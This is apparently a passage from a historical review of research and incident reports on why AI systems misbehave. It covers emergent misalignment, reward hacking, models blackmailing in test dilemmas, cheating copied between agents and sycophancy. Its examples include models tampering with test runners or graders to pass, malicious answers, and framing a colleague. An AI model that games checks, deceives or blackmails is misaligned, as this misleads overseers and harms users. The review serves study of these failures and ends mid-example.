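Shah and colleagues built a grid world where an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. The agent could also pick up shields, which earned no points, and a monster that ran into a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield. One agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In tests of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Missing data explain less of this failure, because training had included the information the agent needed. It had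 earned points from apples and never from shields, but preferring shields barely lowered its score in the first 25 steps. Training in episodes of 100 steps removed the problem.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar case in theory. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the delay in the reward shows that it depends on the lamp. But a system whose goal is to light the lamp and one whose goal is to press the button both press it as often as they can, so no amount of training on this behaviour can separate them. The designers would need a situation where the button doesn't work, or a way to look inside the system.

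Sometimes a system itself creates a situation missing from its training. In another of Shah and colleagues' worlds, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer there were. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it was good enough, it stripped the land almost bare and earned almost no reward for a long time. Because it was still learning, it eventually learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where the slowest rate of regrowth was zero, the trees died out and further learning could not bring them back.

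Describing a system as having a goal is most useful for predicting what it will do in a new situation. Anyone who knew that the CoinRun agent moved right could have guessed that it would go through a permeable wall, which they could not have predicted just from knowing that the data were underspecified. Goals add little to descriptions of classifiers. Shah and colleagues say that a network that reacts to rulers in photographs of skin has the goal of detecting rulers, but "shortcut" describes this well enough. Langosco and colleagues studied only reinforcement learning, partly because ability and goal are hard to separate in a system that only gives labels.

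Researchers did not know how often training produces a wrong goal, because they had chosen most of their examples for having failed. Shah and colleagues pointed out that countless features of the world stay fixed during any training run. For example, an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before 2020 might have learned to book restaurants, when she wanted to meet friends wherever she preferred. The difference would have appeared only in a pandemic. They proposed varying such features in tests and counting how many lead to a wrong goal.

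## 2022–2026: experiments on how trained behaviour spreads in language models

Varying one feature at a time and counting the wrong goals works well in a maze that contains little besides a mouse and some cheese, but it is much harder with a language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages and other writing, and so picks up how doctors, novelists, swindlers and fictional robots express themselves. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples or rewards, until it behaves like a helpful assistant.

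The CoinRun agent was trained from scratch, so it learned all its behaviour from the game. Fine-tuning starts with a network that can already produce many kinds of behaviour and changes how likely each kind is to appear. A few thousand examples on one subject can therefore change a model's answers on subjects the examples never mention. So researchers who had been asking which goal a system learned began to ask what else the training had taught it.

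### Insecure code and hostile answers

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code in which the assistant's reply contained a security hole and did not mention it. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The replies were still insecure, but the model trained on them did not show this broader misbehaviour.

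Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the main result at OpenAI and added controls. They trained one copy of GPT-4o on insecure code and another on secure answers to the same requests. They also wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies on correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong advice. They then asked every copy 44 unrelated questions and counted only answers that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Only the copies trained on insecure code or wrong advice gave such answers. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first.

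The misbehaviour was also easy to remove. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's rate of misbehaviour to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

The researchers deliberately wrote thousands of bad answers to train these models. The experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects, but not how often this happens in products. Wang and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen by accident if a developer's data contain enough wrong answers, or if a grader cannot tell wrong answers from right ones and rewards both.

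### The persona account

Wang and colleagues explain the spread by what a network learns in pretraining. Because it learns to continue all sorts of text, it can imitate many characters, including nasty ones. Training it on bad answers strengthens the characters that would give such answers, along with their other traits.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could account for the security class. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a reply has a 99.9% chance of coming from a helpful character and a 0.1% chance of coming from a malicious one. The helpful character adds a security hole without mentioning it in 1 reply in 100, and the malicious one does so in 1 in 2. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, so its probability is 71% after two examples and 99% after three. But if the user has asked for insecure code, both characters supply it equally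 often, and the probability stays at 0.1%. Real training makes many small changes to weights and does not perform this calculation. The result also depends on which characters are available, since an incompetent programmer would explain the insecure code as well as a malicious one.

Wang and colleagues looked for the characters inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, each of which is active in only some texts. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They added each feature to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activity to see whether the answers improved. These tests identified the ten features that controlled the behaviour most strongly. The strongest, which they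 call the toxic persona, is most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others are active in sarcasm and satirical bad advice.

This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the features and the behaviour changed as a result. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same pattern in four open-weight models. When they strengthened single features in an aligned model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for the texts most closely connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

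A single evil character does not explain all the results. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual mistakes, and none of the ten features reproduced any trained model's whole pattern of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code talked more about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise describe the misalignment as broad but uneven from question to question. They could partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers from the network's activity on them before the narrow training, which supports the view that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model.

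### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Developers train commercial assistants by reinforcement on coding tasks that a program grades automatically, and a model can earn the reward by fooling the grader. This reward hacking can arise in ordinary training, whereas nobody deliberately trains a commercial assistant on thousands of insecure programs. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that reward hacking can also spread to other behaviour. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or in synthetic documents (texts another model writes to resemble ordinary web pages). They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals in unrelated tests.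 Some of the misbehaviour in this and later studies was aimed at evading human oversight.

This experiment is closer to ordinary training than the insecure code experiment, because the tasks were real. But the researchers supplied the cheats, and according to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover them without that help.

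MacDiarmid and colleagues found several ways to limit the spread. The most reliable was inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the broader misbehaviour mostly did not appear. Betley's control had worked in the same way. The bad code was still there, but the request included an innocent reason for it, that it was for a security class.

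Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the comparison on Llama-3.3-70B, a model with public weights. They used 103 programming problems with wrong answers in the tests, so that an honest solution failed. The instructions described two ways to pass anyway, one of which was to end the program before any test ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time, and they scored worse on a set of ten measures of misbehaviour. In one of these measures, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its role if one more human manager breaks the rules, which gives it a motive to frame somebody. Models trained on a version of the tasks without loopholes did not get worse. Neither did models whose instructions said that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", even though they cheated.

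Jose and Stastny then tried to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents saying that cheating helps developers find and repair weak tests. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended this view when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its four training runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on the combined measure, where higher is worse, against 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the chance that those four runs would all score highest is 1 in 126. Some of the gap existed before the cheating began, mostly on one test, but a clear difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

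The researchers conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. In a further experiment, documents that linked cheating with particular ethical opinions produced models that cheated and held those opinions. An investigator could not have predicted the effects of further training from the model's answers about its own beliefs.

### Replications that found less

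*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt by Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AI Security Institute, to reproduce the Anthropic result on four models with public weights. Most training runs produced consistent cheating, but the broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. After training on documents that described the cheats, one small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials. A second run, which differed only in its random seed, did so in 39%, and two runs of a larger model did so in 25% and 15%. On Betley's questions, the same models misbehaved in only 2% to 4% of answers. A control model trained without loopholes also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so the cheating can't account for all of the misbehaviour.

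Golechha and colleagues tested inoculation prompting and found no measurable benefit. However, they agreed with a commenter that little could be concluded about the technique, because there was too little misbehaviour to reduce and the figures were too uncertain.

Yudelson and Ivanov found that the behaviour spread even less. They trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes. They told the models nothing about how to cheat, but both found ways on their own. GPT-OSS sometimes replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success, which let it pass tests the researchers had expected to require real reasoning. Both models then cheated more often on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess test. But they scored close to zero on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except that Kimi sometimes failed one, as it had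 before the training.

Two of their checks make this null result more informative. First, both models did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning of the kind Betley used, so they were not immune. Second, Yudelson and Ivanov reversed the inoculation by telling a model already in training that cheating was evil and that it must never cheat. If a bad character spreads, breaking such an explicit rule should have made the model's broader behaviour worse. Cheating dropped briefly and then returned, but results on the broader tests hardly changed.

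Unlike the other three teams, Yudelson and Ivanov never described the cheats. They suggest that a description may lead a model to treat many separate tricks as one trait, which may already be associated with villains. The idea is plausible but untested, because the studies also differed in their models, tasks and training settings. In Wang and colleagues' study, a model trained to cheat on real coding problems gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, though it became more deceptive.

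### Goals, personas and habits

These results bear on what a model learns when training rewards cheating. Four accounts lead to different expectations about its later behaviour:

| What the training produced | Expected on a new task with a score | Expected in a conversation with no score |
|---|---|---|
| A coherent goal, such as a high score by any means | A determined search for a way to cheat | Normal behaviour |
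| A persona, the sort of character who cheats | Cheating | Other bad traits, such as malice |
| A bundle of habits tied to particular situations | Cheating if the task resembles the training | Normal behaviour |
| Nothing stable | Different behaviour on each attempt | Different behaviour on each attempt |

The bundle-of-habits explanation best fits Yudelson and Ivanov's models. The models cheated readily on tasks like those in training, but on other tasks they missed loopholes that the researchers considered obvious. In one maze task, the models could have found a file that determined the reward. They usually didn't look at it, though on the few occasions when a model did, it exploited the file successfully. A system whose overriding goal was a high score would have searched harder. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might produce such a system, and nearly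 all their training tasks involved software.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives another sign that trained habits can depend on context. It describes an arithmetic task where a model can rewrite the program that checks its answers. During training, the instructions included a sentence that encouraged two small models to use this loophole, and they cheated almost every time. Without that sentence, the cheating almost disappeared. This suggests a second explanation for why inoculation prompting works. The persona account holds that permission stops cheating from indicating a bad character, but training may instead tie the cheating to the wording of the instructions.

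The persona account better explains the results from insecure code and bad advice, where models became hostile in conversations that looked nothing like the training. An experiment by Wang and colleagues also supports it. They trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding inaccurate answers, and broad misalignment appeared even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy" persona in the reasoning they wrote before answering. Different kinds of training may work in different ways, and betraying a user's trust may reveal more about character than exploiting a faulty test.

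### Errors without a pattern

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's failure comes from a consistent tendency at all. They borrowed a method from statistics that splits error into two parts. Bias is the error in a system's average behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour scatters around that average:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

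Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model fails in exactly the same way each time, and approaches 1 as its failures become inconsistent.

Suppose an agent repeatedly attempts a programming task that has four tests. Each test counts 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the error is the average squared distance from 1. If the agent passes a test in a share $p$ of its attempts, the error on that test is $1-p$, which divides into a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaged over the four tests, three invented agents compare as follows:

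| Agent | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test and passes the rest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each test in 25% of attempts | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |
| Fails each test in 10% of attempts | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The first two agents fail equally often, but only the first has a fault that an investigator could reproduce on demand.

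Hägele and colleagues tested several models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Because hard questions take longer, the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Errors in the longer half were clearly more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors became less consistent or stayed about the same. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but an agent can't average over attempts when an action is irreversible, such as deleting a file.

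From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal. The measurements are sound, but they support this prediction only weakly. Error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while a model improves, as it does between the second and third agents in the table. It also doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. A model that pursued one bad aim in a different way each time could also look incoherent, because the measure compares outcomes on particular tests, not the purpose behind them.

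The choice of tasks matters more for the history of reward hacking. The software repair tasks measure error by whether the code passes the tests, so an agent that cheated its way past them every time would have an error of zero. Hägele and colleagues accept a version of this point. They believe the objectives in their tasks had no serious fault, but they worry that where an objective is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. Their results therefore mean that investigators should rule out random failure, by running the same case many times, before they attribute a goal to a model, but faulty rewards remain as important as before.

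### Reasons carry over better than drills

If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow set of examples, good behaviour might too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a fault that arose from Anthropic's ordinary training. In fictional dilemmas, the Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail or other serious misconduct to achieve an assigned goal.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three causes. The training meant to make Claude harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from training on other skills, or the harmlessness training might have had a gap. They settled on the gap. Almost all of that training consisted of conversations, but in the dilemmas Claude acted on its own with tools, and there it seems to have relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In one test, the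 model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further reinforcement learning also reduced the misconduct, which would not be expected if the rewards were causing it.

They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three test dilemmas. They measured the size of each set in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

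| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Surprisingly, training on thousands of examples of the right decision in situations very like the test made only a modest difference (second row). The advice in the last row came from ordinary conversations in which the user had the dilemma and the AI had no action to take, yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a wider automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like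 cases, by contrast, can lower the measured rate without making the model safer in general.

The reasons may not account for the whole effect. To produce answers that included reasons, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions about values such as honesty and respect for rules, so the better examples differed in more than the presence of an explanation. For the advice set, Claude also rewrote each answer in another pass to fit the company's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%. The quality of the answers therefore mattered a great deal, and the experiment does not fully separate the effect of good reasons from that of generally better replies.

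Synthetic documents also helped here. In another experiment, texts about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is compatible with Jose and Stastny's failure because the two sets of documents had different purposes. Anthropic's added examples of good AI characters, while Jose and Stastny's were meant to persuade a model that something it associated with bad characters was fine. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

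Anthropic has used these methods in its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, so the evidence is not limited to laboratory experiments. The company trained an earlier release, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test. That model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted on December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post sets out priorities rather than experimental results, but its claims are consistent with the drilling results and with the context-bound habits that Yudelson and Ivanov describe. Lindsey's team, another group at Anthropic, studies the inner workings of models. According to the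 post, it now spends much of its effort tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, partly because of incidents in which models attacked real systems.

### Cheating that spreads without training

All these explanations place the cause in training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that behaviour can also spread among models whose weights never change. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each a single session of a model at work, Vaid gave released models programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade any special code to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

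Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not given it.

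When agents saw a record of a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then changed the label and kept the cheat the same. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Approval therefore affects copying but can't fully explain it. The record also shows a method that passes, which an honest agent doesn't have.

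Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. In one experiment with a single cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

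The habit lasted only while the agent could still see the earlier conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the shared record. The cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Because the model's weights had not changed, a developer could address the habit without retraining, either by rewording the instructions or by withholding the "accepted" label until the code had passed hidden tests.

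Training still affects how a model responds to such a record. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. To explain why a particular agent cheated, an investigator would need the exact instructions and shared record it saw, as well as its training history.

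## 2019–2026: what developers' postmortems trace to code, prompts and reward settings

Usually only the developer of a commercial model has its instructions, logs and training history. Some developers now publish parts of these in postmortems, which are written accounts of an incident and its causes. The Cambridge programmers used the same word for a printout of the memory after a program stopped. Postmortems are useful for testing how much the oldest explanation, a mistake in the code, still explains. But the developer decides what to disclose, and a bug may be less embarrassing to admit than a bad decision.

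### The same model on faulty servers

In April 2024 some users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced, that the model was a file that never changed, that every server loaded the same copy, and that he saw no way for it to drift. Users made similar complaints in August 2025, and this time they were right. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the software around the model file, which sends each request to a server, runs the calculations and chooses the words.

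One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. A user who had one request sent to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. Another bug, a wrong setting on one type of server, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

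The remaining bug was harder to find. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random from the most likely. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished from the list, and they added a workaround. They later blamed a mismatch between two number formats. The shorter format stores both 0.4000 and 0.4005 as about 0.4004, so steps that use it treat the two as tied, while steps that use the longer format rank 0.4005 higher. In August 2025 the engineers believed they had fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely of these, but for some batch sizes it returned completely wrong results. The workaround had been hiding this fault, much as the Therac-20's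 protective circuits had hidden its software error.

Anthropic found the fault difficult to reproduce because it came and went with unrelated changes, including whether debugging tools were on. The company's benchmarks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping it isolate the bugs. It fixed the fault by replacing the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly slower.

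Mike Hearn, a programmer whom InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code automatically. It was a reasonable complaint, but such tests would not have been enough for the next incident. In the spring of 2026 users again reported that Claude had become worse, mainly in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the reports to three changes:

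- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten long waits. The software did what its makers intended, but users preferred better answers, and the company reversed the decision on April 7.
- On March 26 it released code that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the code deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with little record of why it had done what it had done.
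- On April 16 it added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between uses of a tool. One set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. When engineers later asked two of their own models to review the faulty change, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

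Engineers found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the model's instructions and running a broader set of tests than before. This technique, called ablation, takes little work when applied to instructions because it requires no retraining. None of the six repairs in these two postmortems required retraining either. Of the six problems that users took for a worse model, four were bugs, if a wrong server setting counts as one, and two were deliberate choices.

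### Grok's changed instructions

A system prompt is the instructions a developer places before each conversation. Changing one sentence of it can alter every answer a model gives, within minutes and with no new training. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X, whatever people had asked. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked to confirm a baseball player's salary and got a discussion of attacks on white farmers.

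xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that somebody had got around its review process for such changes, and it promised further checks. The explanation fits the behaviour well. The answers started suddenly, kept to one subject and stopped within hours, which would be odd for something the model had learned in training.

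Critics doubted the rest of xAI's account. The company did not say who had made the change, and Platformer reported that someone deleted many of the replies and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also attributed an incident in February to an unauthorized change. After the May incident, the company published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that outsiders could at least see the official instructions.

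In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler. It also repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). In a statement reproduced in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025), xAI said that an update on the night of July 7 to code "upstream" of the bot had accidentally brought back old instructions, which made Grok too ready to echo other users' posts, including those of extremists. The company stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

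But a few days earlier xAI had deliberately changed the published prompt. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the new text included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That left two possible causes, one accidental and one intended, and xAI named the accidental one in its statement. Running the same model with each set of instructions separately, then with both, and counting the offensive replies would show how much each contributed.

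Neither set of instructions fully explains Grok's output. An instruction to be blunt or politically incorrect doesn't mention Hitler, so the references to him came from what the model had learned. Czopek also thinks Grok's training probably played a role. The July episode could still have been a bug in the strict sense, since the system received instructions its developers had meant to retire. The bug's effect depended on how the model had learned to respond to such instructions.

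### A reversed sign in the training code

All the faults so far occurred while a finished model was in use. A fault in the training code works differently, because it can change what the model learns. The clearest case is from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. People looked at four continuations and chose the most positive one. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate any continuation $y$ of a passage $x$. They then trained the language model to maximise

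$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the predicted rating, $\rho$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the model in training. The second term penalizes $\pi$ for diverging from $\rho$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\pi$ makes a continuation much more likely than $\rho$ did, the fraction is large and the reward falls. Without this penalty, the model produced strings of words that the reward model rated highly but no person would write, such as one that kept repeating "easily".

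One day, when the researchers reorganised their code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole of $R$ turns it into $-r + \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$. The model then earns points both for low ratings and for text that the original model would hardly ever produce, which should lead to gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The paper does not print the faulty code, but the result it describes fits a penalty whose sign had changed twice and so ended up correct:

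$$R_{\text{bug}}(x,y) = -r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The model was now being trained to write the worst-rated text that still sounded like a book. Ziegler and colleagues had told their raters to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, even cheerful ones, so the model quickly learned to produce nothing else, however innocent the opening passage.

An example with invented numbers shows why the penalty matters so much. With the correct reward, the best possible policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$. With the bug, this becomes $\rho\,e^{-r/\beta}$. Let $\beta = 1$ and suppose there are only four continuations:

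| Continuation | Probability in the original model | Rating | Probability after correct training | Probability with the bug | Score for always writing this if both terms were reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 20% | 2 | 65% | 1% | −0.4 |
| Neutral | 79.9% | 0 | 35% | 21% | 0.2 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.1% | −8 | Almost 0 | 78% | 14.9 |
| Gibberish | One in a trillion | −1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 28.6 |

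In the last column, gibberish wins because it is so improbable. With the actual bug, the penalty rules out gibberish, and the explicit text's share of continuations rises from one in a thousand to more than three in four.

This was a simple implementation error, the same kind as the corridor robot's −1. A programmer could have caught it by running the code on one cheerful and one miserable continuation and checking which earned the higher reward. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the error only after the run ended. They suggested letting any rater who saw the text going wrong halt the training, much as a worker on Toyota's assembly lines can pull a cord to stop production.

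The explicit text traced back to the raters' rule, though nobody had written an instruction to produce it. The rule was sensible and the reward model had learned it accurately, but the bug reversed it, making explicit text the target. As with the corridor robot, correcting the sign would not have fixed the model without retraining.

### A grader that left the answers in memory

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write faster kernels, the small programs that do AI arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics processors. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company claimed enormous speedups, but outsiders could not confirm them. One user found that a supposed improvement made training three times slower. In Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, Lucas Beyer of OpenAI blamed a subtle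 error in the company's code and added that getting wildly different results from two runs of the same benchmark should have made the developers stop and think.

Sakana then said that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, explains such a bug in KernelBench, a standard set of tasks for these systems. To test a new kernel, the grader first ran a trusted version of the same calculation. It then gave the new kernel the same memory for its output, with the right answers still in it. If the task had a million outputs and the new kernel calculated only the first ten thousand, the other 990,000 would already be correct. The kernel would pass and look very fast because it had done only 1% of the work. The fix was to run the new kernel first.

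Beyer called this incident a bug and Sakana called it cheating, and both descriptions are accurate. There was a bug, and Sakana's search kept the programs that benefited from it because they scored best, as Feldt's search for aircraft brakes had done in 1997. The word "cheating" adds little to the diagnosis, since an engineer would repair the grader in the same way whether the system had looked for the loophole or stumbled on it.

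Fixing the one bug was not enough. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) at Sakana ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with loopholes. Some kernels appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster because they skipped operations that made no difference in the particular test or had the expected outputs written into them. Each task also tested only one size and arrangement of input, so a kernel that failed on all others could pass.

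These further loopholes are closer to specification faults. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes explicitly stating the missing requirement that a kernel must be correct for every input shape it is supposed to handle, including shapes held back from the tests. It adds that this would not eliminate reward hacking. Lange and colleagues built a stricter grader that varies the inputs and starting values and measures speed in several ways.

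Sakana's system used existing models to search for programs and did not change the models' weights, so its developers could discard the bad programs, correct the grader and search again. If the same grader supplies the rewards in reinforcement learning, the bug trains the model to write incomplete kernels, so Kevin's developers had to repair KernelBench before using it for training.

### Too much flattery

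The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. No coding error is known to have caused this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

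Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, and that two new signals each give the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If one new signal makes up 30% of the total reward, the candid answer still wins:

$$0.7 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.69$$

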